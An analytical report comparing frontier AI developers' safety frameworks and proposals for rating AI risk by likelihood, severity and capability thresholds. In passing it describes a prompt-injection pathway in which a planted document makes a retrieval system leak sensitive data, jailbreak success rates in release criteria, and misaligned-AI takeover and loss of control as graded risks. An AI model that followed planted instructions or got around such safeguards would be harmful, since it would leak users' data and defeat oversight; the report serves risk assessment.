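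SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for prioritising severe and probable risks, the highest mark any of the twelve developers received on that item, and called its process "unusually clear". The mark is hard to defend. Cohere assesses both likelihood and severity, but it doesn't explain how to choose between a likely harm and a severe one. The reviewers add that the priorities seem to come from the full range of risks, although elsewhere they criticise Cohere for excluding catastrophic ones. They also state in their main text that no developer publishes probability or severity scores, but their criterion accepts ratings in words, and Cohere's table contains eight of these.

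SaferAI gave Cohere 10% for the exclusions themselves, the mark for items that a framework barely acknowledges. It wanted Cohere to cite the studies it criticises, and noted that Cohere doesn't explain what would change its decision. Both complaints are fair, and the second is especially important because a company that waits for evidence should say what evidence would be enough. But Cohere gives specific reasons, so 25%, the next mark up and the one for a partial answer, would have been more accurate.

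### NAVER's matrix before and after 2026

The first edition of NAVER's framework (2024), which the company now calls the beta, has separate tools for two kinds of risk. One tool covers loss of control, which NAVER defines as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". NAVER calls this tool a risk assessment scale, but in practice it is a timetable for evaluations. NAVER aimed to evaluate the most capable AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

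NAVER's tool for assessing misuse was a two-by-two matrix. One axis was the system's purpose, general or special, with biochemical weapons as the example of a special use. The other was the need for safety guardrails, low or high. NAVER would release and monitor a general system with a low need for guardrails, but would not release a special one with a high need. The beta asked teams to "calculate the probability of risks" but didn't explain how the result affected the choice of cell.

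NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, replaced this with an "AI Impact Assessment Matrix".

| | 2024 beta | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rows distinguish | General or special purpose | Special domain, or general domain with broad or narrow scope |
| What the columns distinguish | Low or high need for guardrails | High or low impact |
| Strictest response in the matrix | Do not deploy | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
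| Loss of control | Evaluation every three months or at a sixfold gain | No mention |

"Special domain" now covers areas where services use high-impact AI as defined by South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. A service in a special domain is a "high" risk if its impact on people is high and a "notable" risk if its impact is low. In the general domain, a service with a narrow scope and a low impact is a "low" risk, which NAVER handles mainly by responding to problems after launch.

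The new matrix has no likelihood axis. Impact is close to severity, and scope is a rough guide to how many people a service might affect. Suppose NAVER runs two shopping agents of equal scope, one that pays the wrong seller in one order in a thousand and another that does so in one order in a million. If the harm to each customer is the same, both agents belong in the same cell. Fixing 99% of an agent's errors wouldn't change its rating either. NAVER doesn't define high and low impact, so some teams may consider likelihood when they rate impact, but readers couldn't tell from the result whether they had.

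This is a reasonable way to decide how much checking a service needs before launch. A team often has little data on how frequently a new service will fail, and it usually knows more about who will use it and what could go wrong. But the cells are labelled with levels of risk, which by the usual definition depend on likelihood. "High-impact service" would be more accurate than "High AI Service Risk".

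NAVER gives three reasons for the change. The same model can need different safeguards in different services, NAVER now combines several models in a single service, and it has to keep up with the new law. These are good reasons to assess services as well as models, but they don't justify no longer assessing the most capable models for loss of control, and NAVER doesn't otherwise explain that omission.

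Version 2.0 builds only on the beta's misuse risks and leaves out loss of control. It sorts risks by whom they affect (users, members of society or the AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). Loss of control would fit one of these nine combinations, because an AI system that escaped human control could threaten the lives of members of society. Version 2.0 also drops the quarterly evaluation and no longer mentions biochemical weapons. The timing of these changes is awkward, because NAVER describes its services as moving towards agents that reason and act autonomously within limits set by users. NAVER promises to look at risks that "need to be newly defined", and it could reintroduce loss of control as one of them.

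NAVER's matrix no longer includes "do not deploy", so it no longer commits the company to stopping a launch in any particular case. This may be less serious than it looks, because NAVER can presumably still stop a launch. It still checks whether each service meets its safety standards, and its board has the final say on safety matters.

SaferAI scored only the beta, so its scores for NAVER apply to a framework the company has since replaced. It gave NAVER 0% for both its risk modelling methodology and its prioritisation of severe and probable risks. Both scores are fair, since the beta includes no method for calculating the probabilities it mentions and no way of ranking one misuse against another.

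The 90% score for how often NAVER evaluates its models is too high. The three-month cycle is clear, but the sixfold gain in performance is not. The reviewers partly acknowledge this by asking which tasks the gain refers to. On a test scored out of 100, a model that already gets 30 can never improve sixfold. NAVER suggested computing power as an indicator, which has no such ceiling, but didn't set a figure. In version 2.0, NAVER promises "ongoing" evaluations without a schedule, so that version would lose most of this mark.

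SaferAI also gave the beta 50% for its rules on whether to release a system. It called the matrix clear but found that NAVER didn't fully explain the basis for decisions or who makes them. It is right about the basis, since the beta never defines a "high" need for guardrails. But NAVER does say that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, a statement SaferAI quoted when it gave the company 90% for board oversight. The beta doesn't specify who decides when the working group below the board doesn't escalate a case.

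## Capability thresholds in place of likelihood and severity scores

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. All but those of NVIDIA, Cohere and NAVER include capability thresholds. The best-known frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rely on thresholds instead of a likelihood-severity matrix.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that obliges a developer to add safeguards once a model reaches it. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Assessors start from the model and test whether it can do this, without estimating how many people will try to make a weapon. With a matrix, they would start from a harm and grade how probable and how bad it is.

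Capability thresholds can have labels that make them look like matrix scores. Microsoft, in passages that METR reproduces, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk based on their abilities. A model is "medium" if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon, and it can be "critical" if it makes building and delivering one much easier for a low-skilled person.

### One threshold from start to finish

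The steps are easiest to follow in the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). Meta begins with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that AI has made much cheaper or easier and that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It then writes a threat scenario, its term for a route to the outcome. In the scenario for this cyberattack, attackers use an AI system to break into an organisation with ordinary defences and hold it to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets.

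Meta then lists the abilities that would make the scenario possible, including running a whole intrusion without triggering alarms and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

The first test consists of simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and minimal defences. Meta measures the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If this chance is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" and needs no further hacking tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. These would confirm the "high" rating if, for example, the model broke into one realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard defences.

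A 75% pass mark is fairly easy to reach when a model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If the attempts were independent and the challenges equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would pass, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.87^10, or about 25%. A low bar is sensible for a first test, where wrongly clearing a dangerous model is worse than sending a harmless one for more testing.

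A "high" rating triggers tighter control over access to the model's weights, the files needed to copy it. Meta can then deploy the model only with safeguards that it has shown to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For hacking, these include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. Meta's 2025 version had a stricter response, "do not release", but it applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now a model only has to "substantially contribute" to one to be rated "high".

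Meta can complete all these steps without estimating how many criminals would attempt such an attack or how often they would succeed. It doesn't put a figure on "significant financial loss" either.

### Where likelihood and severity still enter

Likelihood and severity do influence which harms a company covers, where it sets its thresholds and whether it considers its safeguards good enough. Meta's framework shows this, as do version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in August 2026.

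*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critical essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes similar wording from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of March 2025. Anthropic has since issued version 3 of the policy and begun publishing risk reports, so the 2025 wording shows only its earlier approach.

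| Company | Decision | Words for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether safeguards are good enough | "the increase in likelihood of harm" |
| OpenAI | Whether safeguards are good enough | "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" |
| Meta | Whether a model is "critical" | "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound" |
| Anthropic (March 2025) | Which threats to study | "the most likely and consequential threat models" |

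None of these phrases includes a probability. Meta's is the most unusual because a model can get the strictest rating if it could make a new kind of catastrophe possible and Meta can't put bounds on the likelihood or severity.

OpenAI uses severity mainly to decide which risks to track. It tracks a capability area only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable without frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

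None of the five criteria concerns how probable the harm is. "Plausible" only means that someone can trace a causal path to the harm. A disaster with a one-in-a-million yearly chance could therefore qualify, while a severe harm with a 10% yearly chance would not if it developed slowly and people could repair it. Meta's criteria are almost the same. Both sets suit a policy reserved for sudden catastrophes, but a company that used either to rank all its risks would neglect some large ones.

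Google's main test, which it calls an "inherent risk assessment", compares a model's abilities with Google's capability thresholds. Google treats a model below all of them as an acceptable risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. "Capability assessment" would be a clearer name, since readers who know the current term from corporate risk registers would expect the test to rate likelihood and severity before controls.

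Google addresses likelihood more fully at the next stage, the residual risk assessment. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the company can consider how likely people are to misuse it, how likely they are to get around the safeguards, and what the consequences would be. Google also distinguishes two grades of severity, without attaching numbers to either. "Critical capability levels" relate to severe harm, and the "tracked capability levels" introduced in version 3.1 relate to harm that is "significant but not severe".

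One of Google's thresholds depends on probability because it refers to expected harm. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected harm would rise by 20 deaths a year. The model has probably crossed the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but 20 deaths a year may not be enough if it describes the increase in expected harm. Google doesn't specify which it means, and a test of biology skills can't resolve the ambiguity.

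### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) announced that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which closely matches what the EU Code of Practice requires. But OpenAI makes these estimates using risk tiers that describe what a model can do, and it publishes no probabilities.

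The new document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the top two tiers for weapons and for hacking are nearly identical to the older thresholds. If OpenAI had derived the tiers from the ability needed to cause that much harm, they should normally have been lower than the older thresholds, since causing a $1 billion loss takes less skill than causing a $200 billion one. OpenAI therefore seems to have based the tiers mainly on a judgement about abilities and added the severity figure separately.

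### What "cannot rule out" triggered

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Earlier models had reached only the "high" threshold.

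Without waiting for proof, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent. It also paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. A threshold made this quick response possible because nobody had to agree first on the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack.

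The case also shows how much room for judgement a threshold can leave. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a "critical" standard. In August, OpenAI described controls for continuing development and did not announce a general halt. That is consistent with the commitment if the new controls meet the standard, but OpenAI didn't set out the standard in its announcement.

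### The argument for thresholds

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the fullest account of the developers' reasoning. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that decisions should rest mainly on capabilities. Its two main reasons are that people can't yet estimate the probability of unprecedented harms well and that developers can test what a model can do.

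The first premise is well supported. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from records of how frequently components fail. As the Forum points out, AI developers have no comparable history, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from experts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should use probabilities more, but agrees that current estimates are highly unreliable. It adds that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and with what resources.

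A developer has less excuse for leaving out likelihood when it assesses ordinary cybercrime than when it assesses loss of control. Cybercriminals attack companies every day, and insurers and police forces have data on the losses, but nobody has a record of AI systems escaping human control.

The second premise is also broadly right. Anyone with access to the model and the test can rerun a set of hacking challenges, whereas a guess about terrorists' intentions can't be checked this way. But a test shows only what the testers got the model to do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better tools and techniques.

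The conclusion depends on a third premise, that capability is a good guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. The proxy works best for weak models. A model that can't help with a weapon adds little risk, however many terrorists use it. Once a model can help, its test scores no longer show how much risk remains after safeguards.

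The Frontier Model Forum partly recognises this by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. Developers use an enabling capability threshold to decide when to examine a model more closely and prepare safeguards. They use an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release. The argument from testing supports the first kind well but the second much less, because the second depends on what attackers are likely to do.

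Meta's release criteria for biology show the gap. In an example that Meta calls illustrative, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of questions that could help with biological weapons. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the model's safeguards. If a model resisted a trick 40% of the time and attempts were independent, someone who tried it three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. One unsafe answer is far from a weapon, and Meta may raise the figures for more capable models. But judging whether 40% is enough requires some idea of what attackers could do with the answers and how many would try.

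The Forum makes a better case for the timing of safeguards. Under an "if-then" rule, a company adds safeguards when there is evidence that a danger is getting closer. This avoids wasting effort on preparing for abilities that models may not have for years, without waiting for an accident before acting. The company can also write the rule before it has a product to defend.

### Compared with what?

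Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. They can use a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, or they can count only the risk that their model adds to what people can already do with other models.

The second method can miss a large total increase in risk. Suppose twenty companies each release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.1 percentage points. Each can fairly describe its contribution as small, but together they have raised the chance by two percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and leaves the choice of baseline open.

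A fixed baseline avoids the problem but can put a careful company at a disadvantage. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, holding back a second one may prevent little harm. Google therefore takes other companies' models into account when it assesses residual risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. Both companies need at least a rough estimate of likelihood to apply these rules, because they must judge how much risk one more model would add.

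### Using a risk limit to set the threshold

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company, or preferably a regulator, would set the risk threshold, which is the maximum likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. The company would then build a risk model to work out how capable an AI system would have to be to exceed that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would continue to use tests for most day-to-day decisions.

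In the earlier example of the computer worm, the developer accepts at most a 0.3% yearly chance of the worm and thinks there is a 20% chance that a capable group will try to build one in a given year. Without safeguards, the risk reaches the limit when the model gives such a group a 1.5% chance of success (20% × 1.5% = 0.3%), so that is the capability threshold. A model that gives the group a 5% chance is over the threshold, and the developer then needs safeguards that stop at least 70% of such groups (20% × 30% × 5% = 0.3%).

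The developers' best reply is that the threshold depends on guesses that could be wrong. If the chance that a group tries is really 60%, the threshold should be 0.5% instead of 1.5%, and if it is 4%, the threshold should be 7.5%. The developer must also find a test score that corresponds to a 1.5% chance of success, and no hacking challenge measures that chance directly.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them, until risk estimates improve. A developer that declares a level of hacking skill "critical" without explanation has also made a judgement about attackers, but others cannot see what it was.

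They also argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help companies treat different risks consistently. Without one, a company might unknowingly set thresholds that allow far more risk from hacking than from biology. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

They complained that companies in 2024 seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, because many attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences. It could also make thresholds too lax, because a company that assumes there are a handful of attackers when there are thousands will tolerate too much capability in its models.

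Risk thresholds give companies a stronger incentive to skew their estimates than capability thresholds do. If an estimate of 0.4% blocks a release and 0.3% permits it, the company has a strong reason to arrive at 0.3%. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps. For the worm, one expert could estimate how often groups try and another how often they get past the safeguards, so neither would control the result.

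Other industries already use explicit limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The comparison with AI is somewhat unfair, since aviation engineers have decades of data on similar aircraft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative favours a more flexible approach, with numbers for AI risks that people can model and systematic qualitative analysis for the rest.

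### The charge of unstated confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in their MIRI essay, which represents their own views and not necessarily the institute's. They argue that a company that keeps building and releasing models has in effect judged the total risk acceptable, including the risk from dangers it hasn't thought of. If it publishes no estimate of that risk, they argue, it is asking the public to trust a judgment it hasn't justified.

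As part of their evidence, Collman and colleagues reprint sentences from the companies' frameworks with the missing qualifications added, so that safeguards apply to models "assessed as" reaching a threshold instead of models that reach it. The difference matters because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the test misses the ability 10% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, there is still about a 4% chance that it has the ability (3% out of the 73% of cases in which a model passes). A framework that treats the model as "below the threshold" leaves out that chance.

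The essay reviews frameworks published up to March 2025, including OpenAI's from 2023, so some of its criticisms are out of date. Meta now acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model before it crosses one, though the version the essay reviewed already included these. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it later did with Astra. All three companies make real allowances for error, but none publishes an estimate of how often its tests miss a dangerous ability or of the total risk it is taking, so the essay's central criticism still applies to them.

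The charge is less convincing if it means that every omission amounts to a claim that the risk is low. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because persuasion didn't fit the criteria, and OpenAI deals with political manipulation through other policies. That decision is open to objection, but it doesn't show that OpenAI considers manipulation harmless. The charge is much stronger for unknown dangers, which no other policy covers.

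Collman and colleagues argue that publishing estimates would be useful even if the numbers were wrong and critics attacked them, largely because people can challenge and improve a published guess. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. A more serious objection than inaccuracy is that a weak estimate can look more scientific than it is and help a company justify a release it already wanted. Publishing a wide range with the reasoning attached would reduce that danger, though not remove it.

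The essay doesn't follow its own advice when it calls the likelihood of extinction-level disasters from frontier AI research "very high" without giving a figure. It was written by people who don't release the models and so have less of a duty to quantify the risk, but the omission shows how easily people use words in place of numbers. "Cannot rule out" has the same weakness. Taken literally, it applies to almost any ability, so a company that uses the phrase must have some level of doubt in mind. When OpenAI used it about Astra, the company could have meant a 2% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

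## Risk tolerance and severity bands in proposed frameworks

Several research groups want AI developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of harms from their most capable models, instead of relying on capability thresholds alone. Under the simplest proposal, a company would place its risks on a grid, while under the most demanding it would simulate the yearly damage from cybercrime. All the proposals depend on expert guesses, but the more demanding ones split each guess into smaller parts that an outsider can check or dispute.

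### Matrices for AGI companies

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques that industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power use. They "strongly recommend" three of them to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence: risk matrices, taxonomies of risks, and the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting expert forecasts. The three work well together because a taxonomy helps a company list its risks, experts estimate how likely each one is, and the matrix shows which to deal with first.

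Koessler and Schuett admit that, in any matrix, ratings depend on the level of detail, severity scales involve moral judgements, and priority grades can't be added together. They also assume that the company has already decided how much risk it will accept, a question they leave to later research.

The worst AI risks are especially hard to grade. A trillion deaths would clearly be worse than 100 million, but it is much less clear how either compares with lasting environmental damage. Koessler and Schuett therefore suggest that companies could grade the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. For a takeover by a misaligned AI system, for example, a company could grade the emergence of each dangerous ability or tendency that would make one possible.

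Sources of risk are easier to grade because engineers can test for many of them, but the matrix doesn't show how they combine. Suppose a terrorist could exploit two weaknesses in a company's safeguards, with a 20% chance of getting past the prompt filter and an independent 10% chance of getting past the account checks. The chance of success is 2% if the terrorist has to get past both, but 28% if getting past either one is enough. The matrix has the same two entries in both cases. Causal mapping, another technique in the review, would show the difference because it diagrams how events lead to one another.

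Koessler and Schuett's option of grading vulnerability instead of likelihood has a similar drawback. The grade would depend mainly on how well the company's controls work, but could also reflect whether the threat is deliberate and how quickly the harm would happen. The company avoids guessing what attackers intend, but it still has to choose how to weight these factors, and a weak safeguard gets the same grade however many people are trying to defeat it.

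Koessler and Schuett's proposal improves on multiplying likelihood by severity because a company can fill in the matrix's cells by hand and give severity more weight. It keeps most of the other weaknesses of a plain matrix, including the reliance on expert guesses. They don't consider any of the ten techniques sufficient for catastrophic AI risks, even in combination, and they warn that using them without proper training could create a false sense of security.

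### Severity bands up to 500 million deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, keeps the likelihood-severity grid but asks assessors to justify each grade by tracing how the harm would happen. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to break an accident into a series of failures and estimate the chance of each. AI assessors lack the nuclear industry's failure records, so the paper asks them for broad bands instead of exact figures.

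The severity scale has six levels. The table shows where each begins.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2: Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3: Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The death thresholds are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 21 × 34 = 714, and 714 × 55 = 39,270. Each band is therefore wider than the one below it, from a twentyfold range of deaths at level 1 to about 140-fold at level 5. The researchers chose this progression because harm from AI can spread through society and grow from a local incident to a global one.

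Assessors also choose a likelihood level from 0 to 8 for a stated period, such as one year or five. Levels 1 to 8 each cover a tenfold range of probability. The tool then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9 in this grid:

| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 10–100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1–10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 0.1–1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
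| 5: 0.01–0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 0.001–0.01% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

These scales fix several faults of a plain matrix. Their bands are defined by numbers, likelihood is measured over a stated period, and the top severity level starts so high that its lack of an upper limit hardly matters. Harm B from the first section, a $20 billion loss, would be at severity level 3, and the $2 million fraud would fall below the lowest level.

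The tables also contain mistakes that an assessor should correct before using them. Severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million of damage. On that basis, level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the table's $40 billion is probably missing a zero. For job losses, level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but level 5 starts at only 15,000.

The likelihood scale has a gap between level 1, which ends at one in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at one in a trillion. A chance of one in a billion, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures, therefore has no level. Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge small probabilities are also wrong. The table gives rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of level 6, a chance between one in 100 and one in 1,000, but the real chance is one in 46,656, which belongs in level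 4.

### From a planted document to a risk level

Assessors look for harms by working through a list of an AI system's characteristics. The list covers the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and surroundings it has access to, and the parts of society it can affect. For each characteristic, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harms the system could cause through skill as well as by mistake.

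One example in the paper is a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, and that can add documents to the collection on its own. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it. Later, when someone asks a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to the attacker.

The figures here are invented to show how an assessor might grade this pathway over one year:

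| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document | 50% |
| The system adds it to the collection | 40% |
| The system follows the instructions and leaks data | 10% |
| All three happen | 2% |

A leak with a 2% chance of happening has likelihood level 7. If it costs $50 million, its severity level is 1 and its risk level on the grid is 4. If one leak in ten costs $1 billion, the chance of a leak that costly is 0.2%. That outcome has likelihood level 6 and severity level 2, so its risk level is also 4. The method lets assessors record both outcomes, which avoids wrongly pairing the likelihood of any leak with the cost of the worst one.

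The breakdown also shows which estimates are based on evidence. If testers planted 200 such documents and the system followed the instructions in 20, the 10% would be measured, although a real attacker might write more persuasive instructions. The 50% would still be a guess about what attackers will do.

For every scenario, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. In this case, if the system obeyed the instructions 60% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of a leak would rise from 2% to 12%. The $50 million leak would stay at risk level 4, and the $1 billion leak would rise to level 5.

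When a team does the assessment, its members first make separate estimates. If these differ widely, they compare their reasons and can revise their figures. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a danger, but larger teams will tend to produce higher ratings from the same evidence, so ratings from teams of different sizes are not directly comparable.

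The results go into a report card, which shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. It also sorts the scenarios by six kinds of social breakdown, including failures of critical infrastructure, government and public health. A separate log records the reasoning, so readers can trace a 4 on the report card to the 50% figure it came from.

### What the grid still gets wrong

The final grid can put risks in the wrong order even when the reasoning behind each step is careful. A 30% chance of 1,000 deaths gets a risk level of 7 and a 0.05% chance of 10 million deaths gets a 6, although the expected toll is 300 deaths for the first and 5,000 for the second. An assessor who has already estimated probabilities and deaths could avoid this by reporting those estimates alongside the risk level.

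The researchers chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This approach is sensible for finding dangers that other methods overlook, but less suitable for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release, because a tenfold difference in probability could change that decision.

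The method has had little testing. When the paper appeared, the tool was a prototype spreadsheet in its first round of user trials. Specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed it, and they particularly liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. They also suggested exercises to train assessors' judgement before they start. The researchers acknowledged that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, and they left it to future studies to test whether different teams reach consistent results.

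*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls the approach "robust and defensible". This is weak evidence because Anna Katariina Wisakanto, the framework's lead author, co-wrote the paper.

### A tolerance and its paired indicators

A likelihood-severity matrix can rank risks without setting how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to state a risk tolerance first, then derive capability limits and safeguards from it. SaferAI, where most of its authors work, later used the framework to grade developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

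A SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, argues that any company with a capability threshold already has a risk tolerance, even if it doesn't realise it. In the post's example, two people disagree about whether a set of safeguards is good enough. One is worried about a threat that could kill more than a million people, while the other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable. Better tests might help them agree on the probability, but no test of the model can settle how much risk is acceptable.

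Campos and colleagues propose two ways to state a risk tolerance. They prefer to combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of a given financial loss. Where the harm is hard to measure, a company can attach a probability to a description of the harm. Their example is no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

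The company then translates the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value. Once the company has fixed the tolerance and one of these values, the risk model determines the other.

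The framework's example pairs a score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, with a security requirement. If a model scores 60%, the company must maintain "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft of the model, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The original text says damage "below $500M", but the limit only makes sense for damage of at least that amount.

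Campos and colleagues call this example fictional and don't derive the figures. The following invented numbers show what a derivation could look like:

| Situation | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that thieves then cause $500 million of damage | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on Cybench, weaker security | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 60% on Cybench, security level 3 | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 80% on Cybench, security level 3 | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |

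Security level 3 brings the first model within the 1% limit. It isn't enough for the more capable model, which would need security that keeps the chance of theft at 5% or less. If the company can't provide that, Campos and colleagues would require it to pause development until it can.

Criminals could also misuse the model as ordinary customers, and better protection against theft wouldn't stop them. If that added 0.4 percentage points to the 0.8%, the total would be about 1.2%, over the company's limit. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that covers all of a company's risks, so a company that uses most of it on one risk has little left for the others. They ask for separate control indicators for theft and for misuse by customers. For very capable models, they would also require a kind of positive evidence of safety that nobody could yet provide in early 2025.

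They want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, because some safeguards take a long time to build and a company is under less commercial pressure before it has a finished product to release. Companies would use trends in AI performance to predict which limits a model will reach.

The proposal fixes a basic weakness of a plain matrix, where someone can label a cell "medium" without saying whether "medium" is acceptable. It also gives safeguards a target to meet. But a single limit can leave out the worst outcomes. A 0.9% yearly chance of a $500 billion loss would satisfy the 1% limit, even though its expected cost is $4.5 billion a year.

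Campos and colleagues also describe the ideal tolerance as a product of probability and severity. This has a different problem, because the product doesn't distinguish a 0.001% chance of losing $500 billion from a 1% chance of losing $500 million. A company could avoid both problems by setting several probability limits, for example 1% for losses above $500 million and 0.001% for losses above $500 billion.

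Experts still have to guess how a test score relates to real damage. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given set of controls keeps risk within the tolerance. They suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test made up of such tasks would be more informative than ordinary test scores, but the ten-point estimate would still be expert opinion.

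### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

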